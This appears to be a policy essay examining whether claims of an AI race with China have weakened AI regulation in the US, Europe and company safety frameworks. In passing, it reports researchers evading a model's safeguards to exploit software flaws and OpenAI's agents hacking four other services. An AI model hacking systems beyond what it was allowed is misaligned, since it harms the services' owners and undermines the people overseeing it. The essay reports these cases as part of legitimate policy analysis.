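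The vote count makes the defeat look larger than it was. Once the deal had failed, Cruz voted to remove his own proposal, and the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill. Still, the race argument failed to unite the Republican Party, even with the support of White House advisers and some of the country's richest companies. Cruz afterwards named China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with the governor of California and a teachers' union leader, PBS reported, but he did not mention the Republican governors who had opposed it.

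Complying with many different state laws is costly for companies, whatever China does. After the vote, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, told StateScoop that America should not "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork of conflicting state regulations" while competing with China. But a single national law would solve the problem of conflicting rules, and the moratorium would have suspended the state laws without replacing them, so compliance costs explain only part of its appeal.

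Republicans tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December Trump signed an order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The next serious proposal in Congress was milder. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years as part of a federal framework (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

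The fight continued in late November 2026, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency can erase a state's laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The proposals had become shorter and narrower over 18 months of talk of an AI race. This record omits state bills that legislators weakened or never introduced because they expected Washington to override them, and nobody seems to have counted those.

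### From 90 days to 30

The testing order of 2026 is the best American example of the race argument changing a decision. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials began discussing reviews of new models before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security.

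By May the proposal was much weaker. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft in which every step for companies was voluntary. The National Security Agency would run classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified and give the government access up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The draft also barred officials from turning the scheme into a licensing system.

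Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly warned him that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that the order "gets in the way" and that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody".

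Other explanations for the postponement appeared within a day. A source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). People who spoke to Nextgov said that several chief executives could not attend (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). Reports also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who had raised concerns, though Musk denied pressing Trump to shelve the order, according to PYMNTS. The industry was divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the scheme (Fortune, 2026).

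On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order without a ceremony. The one notable change, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), was that the window for government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still counts the window back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The analysis also says that some in the industry had wanted a 14-day window.

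There is fairly good evidence that the race argument mattered here. Trump gave it as his reason on the day, Sacks had apparently made the same argument to him that morning, and the main change was the one that someone worried about speed would want. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, concluded that opponents had used competition with China to block the first draft. Trump's dislike of regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because he signed almost the same text 12 days later.

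A company might want a shorter window for its own reasons, though. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a laboratory that takes part releases its models later than one that doesn't, which is a disadvantage even if every competitor is American. The decision to sign also had supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly took the risks seriously, and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, had joined more than 60 others on the right in asking for mandatory tests. At most, then, the race argument delayed a voluntary scheme by 12 days and cut 60 days from its testing window.

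### When the security argument produced control

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much more drastic step of requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement, set out in a Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

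The letter followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. One of the letter's two legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown called a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. For years the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely is not an export.

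On 26 June the department let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review had supported American AI leadership, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. OpenAI had also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it released the model widely only after the administration approved. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law, and that Biden's order had imposed much less on companies.

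The export controls are the strongest evidence against the view that treating AI as a contest with China always weakens oversight. Rivalry with China helped shorten a voluntary test, but it also led to two commercial products being pulled from the market in one evening. The outcomes may have differed because critics could present the testing order as slowing Americans down, while the export controls appeared to keep something from an enemy.

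The episode is less encouraging for safety than it first looks. The letter restricted who could use the models but set no standard for how the models should behave, so an American with the same method of evading the safeguards did not need a licence. No published test triggered the decision, and the responsible official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026). The administration had also weakened its own legal position. In May 2025 it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created an export category for model weights, as a writer for the Harvard Law Review points out.

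The government's motives are also uncertain. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether officials wanted to improve safety or to crush a company they disliked. Dislike of Anthropic cannot explain the request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to its competitor, so its consent shows little about what it would have accepted otherwise.

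### Competitiveness in Europe

European politicians worry about competitiveness, as Jacques Delors did in 1993, and seldom claim that they are about to win an AI race. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws.

In a speech that April, Draghi recalled Krugman's phrase "dangerous obsession" and conceded that Europe had seemed to prove Krugman right after its debt crisis, when countries held down wages to compete with one another. Draghi's report avoids the simplest version of the mistake. Much as Krugman would have done, it attributes about 70 percent of the gap in income per person between the EU and the United States to lower productivity. It calls for €750 to €800 billion of extra investment a year. Delors had mainly wanted to spend money, but Draghi also blamed regulation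 and wanted to loosen rules. His report counts around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices, to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. In September Draghi publicly called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and in November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay to them.

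The Omnibus has been in force since July 2026. It postponed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for most high-risk uses and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI apps that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse.

The timing suggests that the competitiveness argument mattered, since the Commission changed its position two months after Draghi's speech. But the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were running late, and the Commission gave this as a reason for the delay. Trump was also threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. If the late standards explain the delay, it should end when they are ready, and competitiveness would be the more likely reason for any further postponement.

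The Omnibus bears only indirectly on the dangers that rival countries share. It did not postpone the Act's separate duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Still, Europe has weakened more enacted AI law in the name of competitiveness than the United States has in the name of a race, largely because it had more AI law to begin with.

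### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the reasoning behind such decisions the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should put off regulation until they have an unassailable lead.

The race argument assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow development enough to matter in the race, and that the security gained by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast with few rules. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. Most leads in AI models are short, which counts against the first unless self-improving AI changes the pattern. The second depends on the rule, since some rules slow a country much more than others.

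Abiri finds a version of the same reasoning in China. The government's draft rules on generative AI would have required licences in advance, but the final version of July 2023 dropped that requirement and an unrealistic demand that output be accurate. It kept the security assessments and the controls on political content. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. China has also kept adding rules. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations, which now cover labels on AI-generated content and psychological harm to users. Most of them seem to stem from the government's aim of controlling information, which has little to do with beating America.

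The article is more persuasive about whether the sacrifice is wise than about whether the race argument caused it. Abiri accepts the aim of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. His evidence that politicians reason this way is mostly what they and companies have said. In one of his examples, the farewell address of January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and also that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Biden had signed the order that Trump repealed five days after the address. The same belief about China led Biden to write rules and accompanied Trump's decision to scrap them, so that belief alone does not determine whether a president regulates AI.

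Abiri also thinks the idea survives because it serves powerful groups, since companies prefer freedom and politicians prefer simple stories. If so, refuting the race argument might change little, because those groups could find another.

### Cause or pretext

Explanations other than the race argument fit some of these cases. If lobbying had decided them, the largest companies should have gotten what they wanted, but they did only in part. The moratorium failed although Microsoft and Meta wanted it, and the testing window ended up between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry preferred. General hostility to regulation explains the repeal of Biden's order well, but not the export controls or the request to OpenAI. Compliance costs fit the European delay and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would replace some state rules with a federal framework.

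Fear of losing to China probably isn't why the administration has favored fewer AI rules. If it were, rules would loosen when China catches up and tighten when the American lead is comfortable. But in January 2025 Sacks used China's progress as a reason for fewer rules, and in May 2026 Trump used America's lead as a reason for fewer rules. In June 2026, when Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap had narrowed to a record low, the administration took more control over releases.

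The race argument's history raises the same suspicion. The AI Now Institute traces it through earlier disputes over antitrust and privacy law. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The argument could have come from people who sincerely feared China, or from people who opposed all these laws anyway and found it useful.

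Several kinds of document could help to settle the question:

- Successive drafts of the testing order, with comments, would show who asked for 30 days and why. An estimate of how many days of delay the American lead could absorb would be good evidence that officials took the argument seriously. A note about one company's launch schedule would point the other way.
- Letters or testimony from legislators who changed their minds would show what moved them. Blackburn's objections to the moratorium, for example, were about children and privacy.
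- In Europe, the Commission's internal papers from July to November 2025 could show whether its officials decided on a delay before or after they learned that the standards would be late.

Private statements made before a decision are better evidence than public ones made afterwards, because the speaker has less need to justify anything. Most of the American evidence will take years to appear. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin to request records from Trump's second term five years after he leaves office, in January 2034 if he serves until 2029. The call from Sacks may also have left no written record.

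## How do AI companies use the race argument?

AI companies compete much like Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which Krugman used as an example of how countries do not compete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers and hire from the same small group of researchers. A company that delays a model by two months for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and unlike a country, it can go out of business.

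A leading American AI company's closest competitor is usually another American company. The best models of several American companies were nearly level in March 2026, while Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Suppose a company is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. If it spends six more weeks on tests, it loses first place to the American rival, but the US lead over China shrinks only from seven months to six.

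Rivalry among American companies and rivalry with China also have different remedies. Congress can impose a rule on every American company at once, so that none loses to another by obeying it, but it can't bind companies in China. An executive who blames domestic competition for a shortage of testing may therefore be describing a problem that a U.S. law could solve, but the same law looks like a handicap when the competitor is China.

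### What the companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March and presented its proposals as a way to stay ahead of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The proposals covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government purchasing, and OpenAI cited China in support of all five sets.

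OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and argued that states could enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It wanted companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government to receive liability protection and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. It cited SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the state's governor had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a rule. OpenAI also warned that if Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost their fair use defence, "the race for AI is effectively over".

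These arguments have some merit. A Californian court has little power over a Chinese company that gives away its model's weights and has no office in the state. But authors and newspapers were suing OpenAI over its training data at the time, and a favourable copyright rule would have helped the company in those lawsuits even if China had no AI industry. A liability shield would likewise have helped it against other American plaintiffs.

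OpenAI asked for freedom from rules, but also for federal standards for testing frontier models against national security risks and for classified intelligence about threats. For cooperation abroad, it suggested common standards to protect data centres in allied countries. It proposed no joint safety work with China, which it listed among the countries that should have no access to American AI systems.

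Google made many of the same requests as OpenAI without invoking a threat from China. In its summary of its submission, Google asked the federal government to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, preserve access to training data, and expand the energy supply. It referred to a "global AI competition" and to America's lead, but named no rival country. If Google could argue for these policies without China, OpenAI probably also had reasons for wanting them that didn't depend on China.

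Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the race. Transformer reports that Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the controls tighter. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them, so each position fits the company's business interests, though both may also be sincere.

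The emphasis can change quickly. The first policy priority in OpenAI's June 2026 agenda is safety, beginning with the safety, security and accountability of frontier models (OpenAI, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, the company's first proposal was relief from state laws.

### How the argument took hold in Washington

Companies have used the race argument for years. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman asked American intelligence officials for billions of dollars in 2017, saying that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI had to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2021 twelve former security officials warned in a letter that antitrust bills would hurt the United States in its technology race with China. According to the AI Now Institute, *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations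 funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

Other companies wanted government money. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that America "must win the AI war".

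According to Transformer, the race came to mean different things under Biden and Trump. Many of Biden's officials believed that the first country to build AGI would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and defined winning as having the world use American technology, which favoured exports. Both groups had close ties to people with a stake in the outcome. A foundation that had given OpenAI $30 million also funded think tanks that shaped the Biden controls. The article discloses that this foundation is now Transformer's main funder. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's technology advisers, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

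Transformer shows who made the race argument and who gained from it, but not that officials would have decided differently without it. Its effect on their decisions is especially hard to judge because the same argument supported both tighter and looser controls on chips. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If so, the argument may affect which proposals succeed more than what people propose.

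Some of the people who use the race argument believe it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thought investors were probably following their financial interests, but found that Amodei's and Altman's early writings showed a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. She shared their view that AI is too powerful to let rivals get ahead, and objected mainly that their way of talking could provoke China. She also thought competition with China was almost the only argument that could still win support from both parties for government spending. An executive who sincerely fears China therefore has the same reason to mention it as one who only wants a subsidy, and their speeches aren't enough to tell them apart. Companies' written commitments and their actions when a delay is expensive are better evidence.

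### If a competitor is less careful

Since 2023 the leading companies have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model must have if it reaches them. Some of these policies let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have equivalent ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has such a clause under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only under these conditions:

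- It has rigorously confirmed that the other developer has done this.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to prove it.

The clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer" without distinguishing American companies from Chinese ones, so a Chinese company could trigger it, for example by releasing the weights of a model that is very good at hacking.

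The reasoning is sound for deliberate misuse. Suppose criminals would do 10 units of damage with an unprotected model, and safeguards would cut the damage to 1. If OpenAI has the only model capable of this damage, its safeguards prevent 9 units. If a rival's unprotected model is already available, the criminals will use that one, and OpenAI's safeguards will prevent almost nothing.

The reasoning fails for accidents in which a company loses control of its own system. If two companies each run an independent 5 percent risk of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 9.75 percent. If one company eliminates its own risk, the total falls to 5 percent, even if the other changes nothing. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish the two dangers, although its condition about overall risk should prevent the company from using the clause for such accidents.

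The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor is a weak limit, because if every company had the same clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer in the world. OpenAI can also take competitors' models into account less conspicuously, without meeting the four conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already create. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

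Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that it followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, explaining that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this explanation entirely unconvincing. OpenAI did not cite any competitor, domestic or foreign, when it made that change.

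Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken similar positions. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a note that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to hold back alone until safeguards were ready. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Version 3.4 has been in force since July, according to Anthropic (2026). The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework made some measures conditional on other organisations in the field adopting them too. These provisions, like OpenAI's, concern other developers, not other countries.

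Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that companies should not set these thresholds at all. They point out that during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, American engineers worked out how much risk the public should bear from nuclear power, and elected officials and regulators had a say in the answer. In their view, companies now use a supposed arms race with China to replace such standards with weaker ones of their own. The comparison shows that rivalry between nations does not have to lower safety standards. It is weaker evidence about commercial pressure, because American power stations did not compete with Soviet ones for customers.

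### Two slowdowns

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of its competitor clause. In the summer of 2026, it slowed down despite having an obvious reason to hurry. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the greater caution to the Hugging Face attack in July and to the company's conclusion on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covered.

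The pause is evidence that a company can slow down alone for a few weeks, even with American and Chinese competitors close behind. It is weaker evidence about the clause, because no competitor was known to have released a Critical model without safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's agents had also hacked four other services in July. Another incident might therefore have cost OpenAI more business than the delay did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the industry needed tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries". OpenAI also said it would revise the framework, but it still used the existing danger levels when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

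Anthropic's slowdown gives a rough way to separate the two kinds of rivalry. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

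An American law could force all of Anthropic's domestic competitors to wait, but it would have little control over a company that trains its models in China. If Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days under such a law, he must think that the United States can accept the delay despite China. The most likely reason Anthropic chose only 14 days for itself is then competition with other American companies. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a crude estimate of how much safety time Anthropic gives up because of that competition. However, Amodei may have asked for more than he expects to get, or Anthropic may have needed a shorter period at first for practical reasons. Investors did not react badly, and the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day.

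China limits how far Amodei would slow AI development. He rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so for him the constraint from China matters almost immediately.

### Constraint or excuse

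If China stopped developing AI tomorrow, OpenAI would still want relief from copyright suits and state laws, as well as cheap electricity and government contracts. The race is therefore mostly a convenient argument for these requests, even if the executives who use it are sincere. But Amodei's objection to a long pause would be much weaker, so China seems to be a real constraint for him.

Pressure to release a model a few weeks early falls between these cases. It would be almost as strong without China, because the companies closest behind are American. A federal law could relieve it, and by the end of 2026 some of the executives under that pressure were asking for one. In March 2025, OpenAI had cited China as a reason to exempt companies from state laws on frontier security and to make federal oversight voluntary. Those proposals would have let each company choose to be careful but would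 not have protected it from less careful American competitors.

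## Must a country choose between safety and its lead?

OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in 2025, and David Sacks warned Trump about the testing order in 2026. Both assumed that rules would slow American companies enough to matter in a race with China. China is a good place to test that assumption because it has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for about four years, according to Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

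### Ninety percent correct

China first made rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but its most important rules came after ChatGPT appeared. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm with the government.

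Before release, a company must ask its model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. Sheehan reports that the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, shows how such a test works:

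- The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and updates them every month.
- People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, and software checks at least 1,000. In each check, 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of acceptable questions on subjects such as China's political system and history, so it can't pass by refusing everything.
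- The company must reject any source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy".

The rules slowed companies down. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they finished assessing it, according to Abiri. Sheehan says that other companies waited several months, and that some gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. The process later became faster. Eleven companies had approval within three weeks after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

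In August 2023, China began requiring companies to pass tests before releasing chatbots to the public. Its best models were then far behind American ones, and many people expected the gap to widen, but by early 2025 it had almost closed. When Sacks complained about Biden's order that January, he added that China would "obviously not" do the same, although its testing requirement was already in force.

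### What the catch-up can show

Sheehan claims only that a country can regulate AI and compete in it at the same time. He does not think China caught up because of its regulations, and he does not want Washington to copy them. He gives more credit to China's supply of researchers and to large companies such as Alibaba that can build at scale. Capital and computing power have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage.

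China might have caught up sooner without the rules. It was also following, and a follower can learn from the leader's papers and products while it waits for approval. The same delay could hurt a leader more. The Chinese case therefore shows that a country with strict AI rules need not fall behind, but not whether or how much the rules slowed China.

The design of the rules probably limited how much they held companies back. The Interim Measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company waiting for approval could keep training its next model. Regulators also issued narrow rules quickly and revised them, an approach Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible". They left many details to technical standards that companies help to write. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu helped draft the 2025 standard. Involving companies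 makes the rules easier to follow, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the rules.

For a country in the lead, it matters a lot whether a rule delays releases or slows research. If American models are seven months ahead and a new rule makes each one wait two months for tests, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because the delay doesn't grow. If the rule instead makes American research 10 percent slower while Chinese research keeps its pace, the seven-month lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and disappears after about six years.

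Many rules would to some extent both delay releases and slow research, since a company that sells its models later has less money for research. But proposals that people often discuss together differ in their main effect. A test before public release mostly delays the release. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, which would slow research, as intended.

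### Rules made for censors

A more serious objection is that China wrote its rules mainly to control information. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the standards reflect leaders' worries about output the Communist Party considers objectionable. Of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard, 17 concern discrimination and political or other banned content. Most of the others concern matters such as copyright, privacy and business secrets. None of them explicitly covers help with biological weapons or hacking, or a loss of human control.

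The pass mark also works better for censorship than for preventing catastrophes. A model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are insulting or politically awkward, but even one clear set of instructions for making a pathogen could be unacceptable.

Sheehan argues that Chinese companies became competitive while meeting demands far heavier than anything in Trump's testing order. Their experience is weak evidence about the cost of testing for the most serious dangers, which takes different experts and experiments, but it is better evidence about the burden of testing in general.

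Those demands did not make the companies open about other dangers. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. Some companies may have tested in private, and the 857 releases probably include many minor versions. Still, a country can have strict AI rules and very little public evidence that its models are safe. CSET also doubts that companies in a hurry to release models follow the standards closely.

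### When rules help and when they hurt

Economists have studied the cost of regulation for longer in other industries, especially polluting ones. In 1995 Michael Porter, a Harvard professor known for his work on national competitiveness, and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that repay part or even all of the cost of compliance. Pollution is often wasted material, so a firm that has to reduce it may find savings it had overlooked. Critics of this idea, now called the Porter hypothesis, replied that a profit-seeking firm should find such savings without a law.

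The hypothesis claims that rules prompt innovation and that the innovation pays for the rules. The evidence is stronger for the first claim. In a 2017 review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules can lead to innovation in cleaner technologies and that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. Such small effects weaken predictions of ruin, but they also give little support to the hope that rules will pay for themselves.

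Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb pooled the results of many studies in 2018 and most often found that environmental rules had no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness. Positive effects were more common in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of firms. Abiri overstates these findings by citing them as confirmation that environmental rules consistently drive innovation.

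Innovation also tends to go where a rule directs it. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped Tesla, but it improved electric cars rather than cars in general. Similarly, a rule requiring AI companies to prevent misuse would probably improve safeguards. There is less reason to expect it to improve a model's mathematics or coding, the skills most comparisons between America and China measure.

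Abiri's other examples show that the design of a rule matters, but they don't show that having rules is faster than having none. Britain's financial regulator lets some firms test new products under supervision, in what it calls a sandbox. This reduced the average time to authorisation by 40 percent compared with its usual process, though the regulator chose which firms to admit. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law made drug companies pay fees to support reviews. Regulators with more money and fixed deadlines can clearly work faster, but a ten-month review would still be longer than the average American lead in AI.

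In a 2024 article, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputed the common view that Europe regulated itself out of the technology business. She accepted that Europe's digital laws impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but gave much more weight to its shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The timing supports her argument, because Europe's main privacy law took effect only in 2018, when Google and Amazon already dominated their markets. Europe's AI rules provide less evidence so far, because the Digital Omnibus postponed many of the strictest duties before they applied.

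Some rules slow firms down. Abiri's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many stopped offering some mortgages and lines of credit. Fixed compliance costs hurt small firms most. A $5 million bill is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. An AI rule that applies only to the most expensive models would largely avoid this problem, but a rule that applies to every developer could keep out the newcomers a country needs to stay ahead.

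Critics of China's system and people who envy it also disagree about how strict it is. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Her argument and Sheehan's account could both be right, because the Chinese state can be strict about political content and lenient about much else.

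### Using a lead to buy time

Some people accept that safety takes time and think the leading country can best spare it. On this view, if American companies are seven months ahead, they could use some of those months for testing and safeguards without letting China overtake them. Amodei follows this reasoning in limiting how far he would slow down and in wanting tighter chip controls.

Whether a country must choose between safety and its lead depends on how it gets the lead. A company that skips two months of tests to get two months further ahead gains only the time to do those tests later. Delaying them makes sense if safety work is more productive later. It may be, because researchers can't examine a dangerous model before it exists, and better models can help with the research. But the company will face the same temptation to skip the tests then. Better security and limits on distillation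 lengthen the lead by slowing the rival, so they don't require a company to skip tests.

The plan fails if a government protects every month of its lead, because the lead then adds no safety. Trump put off the testing order in May 2026 partly to protect America's lead. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, he still intended to outpace China, and neither government had agreed to slow anything down, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026).

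Companies have done a little better, since both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work for weeks in 2026. But the seven-month lead is that of the American industry as a whole, which can use most of it for safety only under a law or agreement that covers every company.

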